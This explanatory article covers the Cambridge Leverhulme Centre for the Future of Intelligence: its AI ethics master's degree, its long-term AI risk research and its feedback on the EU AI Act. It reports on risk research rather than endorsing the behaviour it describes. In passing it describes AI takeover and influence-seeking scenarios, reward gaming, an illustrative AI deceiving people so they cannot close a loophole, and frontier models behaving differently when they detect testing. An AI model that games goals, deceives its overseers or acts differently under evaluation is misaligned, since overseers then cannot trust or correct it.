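# The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2021 to 2022: its master's degree, AI risk research, advice on the EU AI Act and partnership with Bonn

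## The centre and its master's degree in AI ethics

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge that studies the nature, ethics and impact of artificial intelligence (AI). It opened in 2016 with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. In 2021 and 2022 the centre began teaching a master's degree, published research on long-term AI risk with a sister centre, advised the European Commission on its draft AI Act and started a research programme with the University of Bonn.

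CFI's older sister centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), studies dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. CSER announced in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) that its researchers had helped to develop the proposal for CFI, which would be a separate centre. The Trust's grant was to fund CFI for ten years. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) lists the philosopher Huw Price and the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as its leaders, with partner groups under Nick Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley.

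CFI and CSER shared staff from the start. Price had co-founded CSER, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worked for both centres, and the two ran a joint programme on AI's long-term impacts, AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR). Price was CFI's Academic Director until October 2021 and then stayed on as chair of its strategy group, according to the centre's profile *Huw Price*. Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former diplomat, was Executive Director in the same period and oversaw researchers in five programmes, according to Loughborough University's *Dr Stephen Cave*. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Stephen Cave* page now lists him as Academic Director.

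The two centres' directors had already written together about a dispute in their field. Some researchers work on present harms, such as biased algorithms and lost privacy, while others worry about more distant and less certain dangers, chiefly AI with broad superhuman abilities. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the split a mistake. They argued that policies and research directions taking shape now could change long-term outcomes, so people who care about the long term should watch the short term. People who work on present harms can in turn use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning. These arguments don't settle how to divide money or attention between the two. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, criticised the terms themselves as ambiguous and a poor description of how researchers' priorities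 differ.

British universities submit case studies of their effects outside academia to a national research assessment. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, from the 2021 round, credits CFI with helping to put AI into the remit of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government advisory body, and with influencing the Charter that the AI company OpenAI published in April 2018. Cambridge wrote this account for assessors, and the evidence for it is uneven. Cambridge quoted Cora Govett, a civil servant whose team helped set up the advisory body, who wrote that Cave "heavily shaped" its early programme of work, but also acknowledged that CFI was one of many organisations lobbying for such a body. For the claim about OpenAI, Cambridge cited a workshop two months before the Charter, other contacts with the company, and a passage in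 the Charter against competitive races that resembles what CFI researchers had written, though OpenAI's staff could have reached that view on their own.

### A part-time degree for people already in work

The master's degree gave CFI a different way to have influence, by teaching the people who buy, build and regulate AI systems. The University of Cambridge announced the part-time Master of Studies (MSt) in AI Ethics and Society on 7 December 2020, according to its *Stephen Cave* news listing, and described it as the UK's first master's degree in the responsible use of AI. CFI would develop and teach the degree with the Institute of Continuing Education, the part of the university that teaches adult students.

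According to the announcement, the degree was intended for people including engineers, policymakers, health administrators and HR managers, and would address questions they meet at work, such as how to tell whether an AI product is trustworthy or guard against algorithmic bias. In an interview with the Institute of Continuing Education, Cave hoped for applicants from industry, the public sector and civil society. Cave wanted graduates to be able to walk into an organisation, work out what might go wrong with its use of AI and propose a remedy, and did not want to "churn out technology naysayers".

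The first course ran from 27 September 2021 to 30 June 2023. The timetable that the Institute of Continuing Education published in advance had four residential weeks in Cambridge, one at the start and the others in January, June and September 2022. Students had to be in Cambridge for twenty weekdays over two years, with online classes in between, so they could keep a job and even live abroad. The full course cost £20,000 for home students and £30,000 for overseas students.

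### The five modules

Module 1, on the nature and history of AI, began with the technical foundations of AI, its current abilities and its uses in different sectors. It then covered the history of AI, including its links to the history of computing and of administration, followed by what intelligence is, how to measure it, and how human, animal and artificial intelligence compare. CFI could draw on its own research for that last topic. Its staff had launched the Animal-AI Olympics in 2019, a competition that gave AI systems the kinds of tests researchers give to animals.

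Module 2 covered ethical and societal challenges. Students used case studies and the critical literature to study privacy, fairness and equality, safety, accountability, and human dignity and autonomy. Across these themes, they also considered how the near-term and long-term challenges of AI relate to each other and how perspectives differ around the world.

Module 3, on theories and methods, was the most academic of the taught modules. It covered philosophical ethics, the history and philosophy of science, literary and cultural studies, and the social and behavioural sciences. It also covered futures studies and foresight, which are structured ways of thinking about what might happen, and critical design, which uses designed objects to question assumptions about technology.

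The second year began with Module 4, on governing AI. Students compared national and international AI policies and examined codes of practice and how organisations applied them. They also studied methods for assessing a system's ethical impact and for designing one ethically, as well as the role of activism and civil society. This was probably the most useful part of the degree for a regulator or a council official, and the first cohort reached it while the EU was still negotiating the draft AI Act.

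Module 5 was the dissertation, an independent research project on a topic that the student agreed with a supervisor. Students did not have to learn to program. *Ahead of the learning curve*, a January 2022 article by Hughes Hall, the Cambridge college that hosted the residential weeks, states that the master's "is not a technical degree".

The assessment was all written work, weighted 8% + (3 × 14%) + 50% = 100%. The table shows how an imaginary student's final grade is calculated.

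| Piece of work | Words | Weight | Example mark | Contribution to final grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 essay | 2,000 | 8% | 60 | 4.8 |
| Module 2 essay | 4,500 | 14% | 65 | 9.1 |
| Module 3 essay | 4,500 | 14% | 70 | 9.8 |
| Module 4 essay | 4,500 | 14% | 65 | 9.1 |
| Dissertation | 15,000 | 50% | 70 | 35.0 |
| Total | 30,500 | 100% | | 67.8 |

Ten more marks on the dissertation would raise this student's grade by five points, compared with 1.4 points for the governance essay and less than one for the opening essay. The opening essay's low weight makes sense because, as Cave told Hughes Hall, some people in the class had not written an essay in decades. Giving half the grade to a long piece of academic research is a little at odds with the promise of practical training, although students could choose a dissertation topic close to their jobs.

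### The "robot revolt" and the syllabus

In the December 2020 announcement of the degree, Cave said that many of AI's risks are "much more immediate than a robot revolt", the story everyone knows from films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The university's examples of these immediate risks were an algorithm that marked down women who applied for jobs and facial recognition that picks out "potential criminals".

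The syllabus went beyond the present-day harms emphasised in the announcement. Module 2 included safety and the link between near-term and long-term challenges (the subject of the 2019 article), and Module 3 taught foresight. But the long-term question was only one topic in one module, and "safety" can refer as easily to a driverless car that brakes too late as to an advanced system that escapes human control. The published outline did not mention existential risk, and a student who wanted to spend two years on that subject could do so only through the choice of dissertation.

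By January 2022 Cave was putting the point more strongly. Hughes Hall's college magazine printed his view that the nearer risks were now "far more immediate and dangerous" than a robot revolt. Calling them more immediate fits the argument for joining the two sets of concerns, but many people who work on existential risk would dispute that they are more dangerous. A college magazine is an unlikely place for careful comparisons of risk, however, so the word "dangerous" should not be read too closely.

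### Was it the first?

The University of Cambridge called the master's degree the first in the UK, while Hughes Hall, Cambridge, called it the world's first degree in the ethical and societal implications of AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Master of Studies* page describes it only as "first-of-its-kind".

The closest earlier British degree is the *MA Philosophy & Artificial Intelligence* that New College of the Humanities in London was advertising in 2020. Its compulsory course in AI and data ethics was worth only 15 of the 120 taught credits, and students spent the rest of their time on subjects such as philosophy of mind, political philosophy or programming in Python. The University of Edinburgh also taught AI ethics before Cambridge did, through a single 20-credit postgraduate course, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which was running in 2019/20.

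The claim that the degree was the first in the UK holds up if it means the first whole master's degree devoted to the ethics of AI, but not if it means the first in which every student had to study the subject. Hughes Hall offered no evidence that it was the first in the world, so it is best not to rely on that claim.

Other universities soon followed Cambridge with similar degrees. In early 2023 Edinburgh was taking applications for a full degree that students could take in one year full-time and entirely by distance learning, according to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *New MsC in Data and AI Ethics*. Leeds now offers a degree with the same name as Cambridge's (University of Leeds, *AI Ethics and Society MSc*). Oxford followed in October 2026 with a master's on governing AI, which the University of Oxford's *New Oxford MSc tackles the challenges of governing AI* (2026) presents as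 a response to questions of accountability, public benefit and legal responsibility.

### What became of it

CFI had planned for 25 students in the first year but enrolled 44, according to Hughes Hall, which attributed the increase to the number and quality of applicants. The students came from business, policy, technology, law and communications, and one was a professor of bioethics. Most reached Cambridge for the first residential week despite the pandemic's travel restrictions, while a few joined by video from Australia and the United States. Cave, the course director, reported "very positive feedback" from them.

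In 2022 the degree won the "Best Course in AI" award from CogX, a London technology festival, and the Institute of Continuing Education has advertised it since. The first cohort had not yet finished, so the judges could not have based their decision on graduates' achievements.

There appear to be no public data on what the degree's graduates went on to do. Cambridge's course pages give no completion rate or number of graduates, and no information about promotions, job changes or decisions influenced by the course. Cave had hoped that employers making important AI appointments would soon look for people with the degree, and said the centre would work with alumni on case studies of how they used what they had learned.

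On 21 November 2023 Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity, with Cave as director, to bring together CFI, CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, whose researchers build AI systems. According to the institute, the three centres continue their separate work and share a structure for joint projects. By then CFI had started a second degree, an MPhil in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. The University of Cambridge describes it as a nine-month, full-time course that prepares students who want to go on to doctoral research. Because the MPhil is full-time, the MSt remains the degree for people with jobs.

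As of late 2026, the MSt is recruiting for September 2027. It has grown to a planned cohort of about 65, with an average of four applications per place, according to *Ethical and social thinking for the age of AI* from University of Cambridge Professional and Continuing Education (formerly the Institute of Continuing Education). That implies roughly 260 applications a year. Students now take the governance module in the first year and theories and methods in the second, and must average at least 60 across the four taught modules before starting the dissertation. The essay lengths and weights are the same as in 2021.

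More surprisingly, the topics listed under each module also match those of 2021 almost word for word, although Cambridge wrote the 2021 versions before ChatGPT existed and Cave had promised that the course would keep evolving. Topics as broad as "current AI policy initiatives worldwide" can cover new material every year, and the lectures have presumably changed much more than the prospectus.

### The fee and the public sector

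The price has risen along with the numbers. For the course that began in 2025, the Institute of Continuing Education charged home students £24,894 and overseas students £37,332. For 2026, *AI Ethics and Society MSt*, on the listings site University Compare, gives fees of £26,136 and £39,198. It labels these "Year 1", but each is 5% above the 2025 fee for the whole course, so they are almost certainly whole-course fees too. If so, the degree costs 31% more than in 2021. Students also pay for travel, food and accommodation during four weeks in Cambridge.

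The fees are awkward for a degree meant to train people in the public and social sectors as well as business. A technology company can treat £20,000 as an ordinary training expense, but a charity or a council often cannot, and an official from a poorer country faced the higher fee from the start. The part-time format helps because mid-career students can keep their salaries, and losing a salary could easily cost them more than the fee. Hospital managers benefit from this as much as software engineers.

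Some public servants enrolled in the master's degree. In the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, Dorian Peters, an Associate Director of CFI, said the students included senior people from most of the major technology companies, as well as lawyers, artists, journalists and staff from big city councils and the NHS. Cambridge has not published a breakdown by sector, so the proportion of council and NHS staff is unknown. It also has not said how many students funded themselves.

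Bursaries would be the obvious remedy, but they have been slow to appear. In January 2022 Hughes Hall hoped that some would be available in future, to attract a more diverse pool of applicants. In November 2023 the new institute had "plans for scholarship initiatives". The 2026 course page offers payment in instalments and refers students to the university's general advice on financial support, but lists no bursary for this degree. Four people apply for each place, so Cambridge can fill the course at the present price even without students from the public sector.

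## Research on the long-term risks of AI

Existential risk was only a small part of the master's degree. CFI studied it mainly through AI:FAR, a joint programme with CSER that aims to make the long-term impacts of AI safe and beneficial for humanity. AI:FAR's researchers study how AI could have lasting or extreme effects on society, look for ways to steer those effects, and take their proposals to governments and companies.

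The AI:FAR programme had three strands. *Futures and foresight* covered forecasting and scenarios, including a role-play exercise about the effects of new AI technology on society and geopolitics. The governance strand, which CFI describes in *Governance, ethics and responsible innovation*, covered norms for AI researchers, international law, and cooperation between Europe, North America and Asia. The safety and security strand covered faked media, military AI, AI in farming, and the dangers of much more general and capable systems.

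In its description of the safety strand, CFI wrote that many of AI's most transformative impacts "remain decades in the future", but that adopting safety norms now would help with later systems. That timescale now looks too long. AI:FAR has since updated its description of the foresight strand to include models that do useful AI research, and in *Research themes* it describes its work as "heavily focused" on powerful general-purpose systems.

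Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh directed the programme. His colleagues around 2021 included Shahar Avin, Haydn Belfield, John Burden, José Hernández-Orallo, Matthijs Maas and Jess Whittlestone. CSER's staff, rather than CFI's, did some of the work. CFI lists Whittlestone as a senior research fellow from 2018 to 2021, but CSER announced in its report for May to September 2020 that she had moved there from CFI, and her papers from 2021 and 2022 give CSER as her affiliation. Burden and Maas joined CSER in the same months of 2020.

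The funding on record went to particular projects and people. Within the safety strand, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on AI risk, funded a CSER project on the dangers of increasingly general AI.

### Which catastrophe?

By 2020 researchers had described several ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe, mostly in blog posts, but it was unclear which ones specialists found most plausible. To find out, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett invited 135 researchers, most of them at AI safety and governance organisations, to take part in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) in August 2020. They received 75 replies (56%) and published a summary on 8 June 2021.

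Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then give the probability of each of these explanations:

- Superintelligence: a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable enough to take over the world.
- Influence-seeking: training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all say over the future.
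- Easy-to-measure goals: AI systems pursue targets that people can measure in place of the things people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its say over the future.
- War: humans fight a catastrophic war that would not have been catastrophic without advances in AI.
- Misuse: someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside a war of that kind.
- Any other scenario.

Scott Alexander illustrated the third of these in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post about the survey on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In his example, a robot police officer ordered to reduce the crime rate makes it as hard as possible to report a crime, then deceives anyone who might close the loophole.

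Respondents did not judge any scenario clearly the most likely. The median probability for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. (Medians, unlike means, need not add up to 100%.) Individual respondents disagreed sharply. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. On average, answers differed from their mean by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. If the respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different answer, the average difference would have been about 28 points. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6.

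Most respondents (69%) gave the classic scenario of a single superintelligence a lower probability than they had when they entered the field. Respondents still worried about AI systems with the wrong goals, however, and the median respondent gave the first three scenarios a total probability of 50%.

The survey went to people who had chosen to work on AI safety or governance, so it cannot show what AI researchers in general thought. Respondents were asked about the cause of a catastrophe, but the published summary doesn't include how likely they thought one was. Scott Alexander, who had seen the unpublished full version, reported on Astral Codex Ten that the median estimate was roughly 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. He also noticed that respondents were slightly inclined to worry most about their own specialism, with those in policy leaning towards war and misuse and those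 in technical work towards failures of design.

The scenarios also overlap, as Clarke and colleagues acknowledged. If a country at war handed its weapons to an AI system that then pursued goals of its own, that could count as war or as influence-seeking. The definition of catastrophe was also very wide, and included a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently short of its potential. The researchers later agreed that they should have made this clearer. The high figure for "other" may therefore reflect awkward categories as much as undiscovered dangers.

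The survey is probably not CFI's work. Sam Clarke gave CFI as his affiliation in 2022, and CSER's profile of him confirms that he worked there but gives no dates. But the survey grew out of AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research programme, and a summer fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which ran from 13 July to 24 August 2020 according to *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020*. Clarke and his co-authors also thanked the AI:FAR group for comments, an acknowledgement usually given to outsiders.

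AI systems often find ways to score well in training without doing what their designers wanted. This is a small-scale version of the easy-to-measure goals problem, one of the mechanisms behind these scenarios, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

### Measuring and monitoring

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Whittlestone, at CSER, and Jack Clark, at the AI company Anthropic, focused on something governments could do straight away. They argued that governments kept finding out about new AI products, such as face recognition and deepfakes, after companies had released them. Officials had inflation figures for managing the economy and traffic data for planning roads, but for AI they mostly relied on meetings of experts.

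In this proposal, measuring means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, such as how often a face-recognition system fails on darker skin. Monitoring means repeating the measurement over time. A single test can show that a product is biased, but the company may update it a month later, so a regulator has to keep testing to know whether the product still meets a standard.

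Whittlestone and Clark used face recognition as their main example because tests for it already existed. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* project found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM changed its system in response. The following year the US standards agency, NIST, tested more than a hundred systems and found significant differences between demographic groups. Each audit covered a single point in time, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to produce such results continuously, using existing datasets to avoid collecting images of more people's faces. They also suggested public rankings, so that buyers could compare products and companies would compete to be the fairest.

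Governments would also watch research that had not yet reached the market. They could count papers to see which fields were attracting attention, follow scores on standard tests, and estimate how much computing power, data and money went into new systems. Tracking computing power would be especially useful as an early warning, since language models tend to become more capable as developers use more of it. A government that knew who was using very large amounts would have some idea of where the next powerful system would come from.

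A measurement office could produce reports that no minister used, so Whittlestone and Clark proposed starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a policy question. One would identify the people missing from AI datasets and pay for data to fill the gaps. Another would hold competitions to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems. Others would record cases of harm from AI nationally, or track the use of AI for particular tasks at work to prepare for changes in jobs.

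They made three predictions about what would happen if governments did nothing. Companies would use the lack of oversight to release AI systems that harmed other people. Governments would fall further behind companies in what they knew, get unpleasant surprises and pass hurried laws. Someone else, most likely industry, would pay for measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests. The third prediction is more striking because Clark worked for one of the companies that governments would be watching.

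Governments did take some action, so these predictions cannot be tested cleanly. The UK's AI Security Institute now examines frontier models, the most capable ones. It has gone further than Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal in at least one respect, by testing some models before their release. The proposal was for governments to test what any customer could buy, without privileged access. Frontier models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently than they would in ordinary use. Auditors of face recognition never had that problem, and the 2021 proposal did not address it.

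### How a company could show that it is trustworthy

In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) asked what developers could do to let outsiders check them. The article, published in *Science* in December 2021, condensed and updated a 2020 report by 59 authors. Avin gave CSER as his affiliation, Belfield gave both CSER and CFI, and Adrian Weller gave CFI, Cambridge's engineering department and the Alan Turing Institute. The other nine authors worked in the engineering department or elsewhere, including two at OpenAI. The Isaac Newton Trust and the Templeton World Charity Foundation had funded Avin, and the Leverhulme Trust had supported Weller through CFI.

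More than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI by 2019, but the public cannot check a bare promise to be fair or safe. Avin and colleagues proposed seven mechanisms to make such promises checkable.

| Mechanism | Gap | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Red teams | Developers can miss ways to misuse or break a system | Specialists attack the system as an enemy would, and share what they learn across companies |
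| Audit trails | Auditors lack standard records | Developers log where training data came from and the results of risk assessments |
| Interpretability | People cannot see why a system produced an output | Researchers develop explanations, and tests of whether the explanations are accurate |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Training can expose personal data | Developers use methods such as training on data that never leaves a person's device |
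| Third-party audits | Companies cannot publish confidential evidence for their claims | An independent auditor sees the evidence and reports on it |
| Bounties | Some faults escape testing before release | Companies pay outsiders who find bias or safety problems |
| Incident sharing | A company that admits a failure harms its own reputation | Companies report failures anonymously to a trusted third party |

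The mechanisms depend on one another. An auditor can do little without an audit trail, and an audit has little effect if a company can fail it without consequences. Bounties came from cybersecurity, where companies once treated people who found flaws as enemies but later started paying them. Twitter had tried the idea for AI in July 2021, offering rewards for finding bias in its image-cropping algorithm. Incident sharing is harder to start because every company would benefit from knowing about the others' failures, but none wants to be the only one disclosing its own.

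Avin and colleagues mostly left aside companies' motives, which is a large omission because a developer can run a red team, publish the flattering results and release the system anyway. They did say that auditors need incentives to report accurately and protection when they raise concerns.

Avin and colleagues pointed out that some of these mechanisms (incident sharing, audit trails and third-party auditors) were already in the EU's draft AI Act. Markus Anderljung, one of the twelve authors, later became a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, according to GovAI's *Markus Anderljung*.

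### A hundred years or more

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022), by Clarke of CFI and Whittlestone of CSER, dealt with the most distant future of the four works. By "long-term" they meant effects on many future generations, a hundred years or more from now. Unlike the survey of researchers, this was a review of existing literature, and it covered good outcomes as well as bad.

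They looked for four kinds of impact. AI could change the chance of a global catastrophe, or of human extinction. It could "lock in" some feature of the world for an extremely long time, for example by keeping a totalitarian regime in power. Or it could make the world persistently better or worse in some other way, for example by ending all disease.

They then sorted the possible impacts into five areas: science, cooperation and conflict, power and inequality, the ways societies form beliefs and solve problems, and the values that steer the future. They were pessimistic overall. They expected AI to worsen conflict on current trends, thought more extreme inequality a real possibility, and saw more reasons for fear than hope about its effects on public reasoning. They thought its effects on science and values could be good or bad. They also reported finding little research on how AI could reduce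 inequality in a lasting way, so their pessimism may partly reflect what other people had chosen to study.

Their argument about science is an example of their reasoning. AI could speed up science by making scientists more productive, by freeing people from other jobs to become scientists, or by producing economic growth that pays for more research. They thought the most dramatic route was for AI to do the research itself. Anyone with enough computers can run many copies of a program at once, all night. In a field where progress depends on testing a huge number of ideas, that could remove an obstacle that human scientists could never have overcome. Their example was AlphaFold 2, an AI system that made a breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins.

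Making a discovery sooner does not always matter in the long run. They pointed out that if Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would probably have done so soon afterwards. A discovery made with AI has lasting effects if it comes in time to prevent a disaster, such as a pandemic, or if humans would never have made it alone. New ways to store energy could make catastrophic climate change less likely, and an understanding of ageing could improve life for every later generation.

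But the same speed could help someone engineer a dangerous pathogen with little expertise. It would also leave governments less time to write rules. They already struggle with the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easiest to control early, when its effects are hard to foresee, and hard to change once they are clear. Clarke and Whittlestone thought the balance of benefit and risk depended on whether AI accelerated the dangerous fields more than the protective ones.

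They left open which abilities AI would need to automate research in different fields. It can already do a great deal in mathematics. As early as July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians, by solving five of the six problems.

### Distant risks and present harms

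Critics of this kind of research argue that it takes ministers' limited time, grants and good researchers away from current problems, such as hiring algorithms that turn people down. They also argue that people are already being harmed today, while the victims in long-term scenarios depend on a chain of guesses. Cave's comments about the "robot revolt" suggest that at least some of this doubt existed inside CFI.

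The AI:FAR researchers thought that much of the work on present harms and long-term risks is the same, as the two centres' directors had argued in 2019. Whittlestone and Clark's main example was bias in products already on sale. They argued that officials who learned to test those products would be better prepared for more powerful ones. Avin and colleagues proposed bounties for finding both bias and safety problems. Clarke and Whittlestone treated discrimination and lost jobs as long-term issues too, because inequality could reinforce itself until it became very hard to reverse. AI:FAR's *Recommendations* call for giving affected communities a role in assessing AI systems and for keeping machine learning out of nuclear weapons systems.

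This argument supports the monitoring proposal and the *Science* article well, because their tools would be worth having even if no catastrophe were ever likely. It gives only weak support to the survey of researchers. Knowing how specialists rank five routes to catastrophe does not help a person whom a face-recognition system has misidentified, so the survey has to be justified by the size of the danger. The complaint about money is probably the easiest to answer, since the Future of Life Institute is unlikely to have spent its grant on hiring algorithms instead. That answer works less well for the time that researchers and ministers spend on long-term risks.

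## Advice to the European Commission on the draft AI Act

AI:FAR's researchers also advised the officials writing the EU's first general law on AI. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a draft AI Act on 21 April 2021. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, the draft was "risk-based", meaning its rules became stricter as the possible harm grew. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities and certain kinds of manipulation. It required companies to tell people when they were dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake, and it placed no new duties on most other systems.

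Most of the draft dealt with high-risk systems. A system was high-risk if it was part of a product that already needed an outside safety check, such as many medical devices, or if its use was listed in Annex III, which covered eight areas, including education, employment, policing and border control. The provider (usually the company that made the system) had to manage its risks throughout its life, train it on suitable data, keep documentation and logs, and give users clear instructions. People had to be able to oversee the system, and it had to be accurate, robust and secure.

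### Advice before the draft

Before the draft Act appeared, the Cambridge group had commented on draft ethics guidelines by the Commission's expert group on AI, and in June 2020 it responded to a public consultation on the Commission's White Paper about regulating AI. In *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*, Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) mainly urged the Commission to keep the White Paper's proposal that independent testing centres check high-risk systems before anyone could use them, and "not water it down". They argued that developers are often not experts in the risks of their own systems, and that self-assessment can fail, as it had at companies such as Volkswagen and Boeing.

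They also wanted more than two levels of risk, records of the computing power behind each system, and attention to harms that appear only at scale. For example, a social media algorithm that is harmless with thousands of users might endanger society with tens of millions.

The Commission did not follow the main recommendation. Under the April 2021 draft, providers of nearly all the systems in Annex III would check their own compliance. Against the group's advice, the draft also exempted high-risk systems already on the market until their design or purpose changed significantly. The draft did have several levels of risk, but Belfield and colleagues acknowledged that Germany's Data Ethics Commission had proposed that first.

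### The comment of May 2021

On 4 May 2021, less than two weeks after the draft came out, seven members of AI:FAR published a short reaction, *Comment on the EU's world-first AI regulation* (Whittlestone, Belfield and colleagues, 2021). They were "very supportive" of the proposal but had three concerns.

They thought the risk levels were unclear. The draft banned some manipulative systems, for example, but it is hard to tell when a system has manipulated someone into harm. Annex III covered areas as broad as education and employment, where some uses are routine paperwork, but left out automated financial trading, cybersecurity and political advertising on social networks.

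Their second concern was that the draft dealt almost entirely with direct harm to individuals and neglected systemic risk. An algorithm that recommends posts may do little damage to any one reader while making public debate more polarised. They left open whether the same regulation could address both kinds of harm.

The third was that nobody had yet worked out how to assess the systems. For instance, the draft required "an appropriate level" of accuracy but didn't say how to decide this. Whittlestone and colleagues welcomed experiments with different methods, as long as companies could not simply "mark their own work". They said the Commission would need to find or set up independent certification bodies.

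### The August feedback and Article 7

The group's formal response, *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, was longer and more specific, and was published on 10 August 2021. Its six authors were Sam Clarke, Jess Whittlestone, Matthijs Maas, Haydn Belfield, José Hernández-Orallo and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who between them worked at CFI, CSER and the Universitat Politècnica de València. They focused on whether the law could adapt to new kinds of AI and whether it could deal with societal harm, meaning damage to shared goods such as trust in information. They no longer asked for independent testing before sale, which had been the main recommendation in 2020.

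Their most important request concerned Article 7, which let the Commission add new uses to Annex III without going through the full process of passing a law. A new use had to pass two tests:

- Area: the use fell within one of the eight areas already in Annex III.
- Risk: it posed at least as much risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already on the list.

Clarke and his co-authors used digital personal assistants to show what these tests would miss. Suppose millions of people ask a general assistant about their symptoms, and it sometimes recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. The harm is serious enough to pass the risk test. But medical advice is not one of the eight areas, so the assistant fails the area test and the Commission cannot add it. (An assistant sold specifically to diagnose illness would probably count as a medical device, and could be high-risk for that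 reason.) The group proposed deleting the area test.

Suppose another assistant slightly favours one political party whenever its users ask about the news. If it has 20 million users and changes the vote of one in a thousand, it changes 20,000 votes, but hardly anyone could show that it had harmed them personally, so it probably fails the risk test. Whether it also fails the area test is less certain, because one of the eight areas was "administration of justice and democratic processes". Since deleting the area test would not be enough to cover this assistant, the group proposed a second change, to let the Commission add systems that posed a substantial risk of societal harm.

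The second change was harder to write into the law. Clarke and colleagues suggested a broader reading of a later paragraph, which required the Commission to consider how severe a harm was and how many people it could affect. But that paragraph referred back to harms to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a broader reading would probably not have added a new kind of harm. Rewriting the risk test itself would have been a more reliable way to add one.

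### The other requests

The group also asked who would be responsible for general-purpose systems. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, had no single intended use. The draft did not make clear whether OpenAI or a company that adapted GPT-3 to help make legal or medical decisions had to meet the high-risk requirements. That company would know how its product would be used, but only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model. In 2020 the group had wanted suppliers of such components to meet the requirements as well. By 2021 it asked only that the Commission settle the question before general-purpose systems became more dominant in the market.

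A company might also play down its use of AI to avoid the law altogether. It could use an AI system to find a pattern in its data, delete the system, and have its staff apply the pattern by hand. The group thought the same requirements should still apply, but admitted that regulators would find this practice hard to detect.

For systems already classed as high-risk, the group wanted providers to assess possible harm to society as well as to individuals. It also worried that industry would capture the "common specifications", detailed technical rules that the Commission could adopt to show companies how to comply. In its example, a company knows that its digital health adviser is less accurate for one group of patients. The company could lobby for a measure of fairness that hides the problem, or alter the test data until the gap is hard to see. To counter this, the group proposed involving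 civil society and the new European AI Board, made up mainly of national regulators.

The group based several of its requests directly on its own research. It wanted Article 15, on accuracy and security, to name red-teaming and bounties, two of the mechanisms in the *Science* article on trustworthy development. It also wanted an anonymous European database of AI incidents and more public money for monitoring AI.

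The group's smallest request was to let the Commission update Annex VIII, which listed the information that providers had to enter in a public database of high-risk systems. The Commission could update some of the other annexes itself, and the group thought that leaving this one out was an oversight. It drafted the missing paragraph so that the Commission could later require details such as the computing power used in training.

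### A more critical reading

Two other academics, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, were much less satisfied with the draft. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), they agreed that different rules for different levels of risk made sense. But they argued that some provisions would achieve little and that enforcement was weak, partly because people harmed by a system had no right to complain to a regulator. They also warned that the Act could prevent EU countries from passing stricter laws of their own.

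Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius shared the Cambridge group's worry about industry's influence over technical rules, but they concentrated on harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write. These were a more important target than common specifications, which under the draft were mainly a fallback for when harmonised standards were missing or inadequate. The Cambridge group mentioned harmonised standards only briefly, when it asked for the AI Board to help write them.

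The two responses differed partly because the Cambridge group mostly asked whether the law would still work when AI had changed, while the legal scholars asked whether it would work at all. The legal scholars' question needed an answer first, and the Cambridge group's general praise for the draft gave the Commission little reason to revisit its decision on self-assessment.

### What the final Act contains

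The EU's two lawmaking bodies, the Parliament and the Council, spent nearly three years negotiating the text. According to European Sources Online, they reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023 and signed the act on 13 June 2024. The table compares the group's requests with the April 2021 draft and the final *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), officially Regulation 2024/1689.

| Request | Draft of April 2021 | Final Act | Result |
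|---|---|---|---|
| Let the Commission add high-risk uses outside the listed areas | Article 7: no | Article 7: no. Article 112: the Commission must report on whether new areas are needed | Not adopted |
| Let it add uses because of societal harm | Article 7: no | Article 7: no | Not adopted |
| Make providers assess societal harm | Article 9: no | Article 9: no. Article 55: yes, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Partly adopted |
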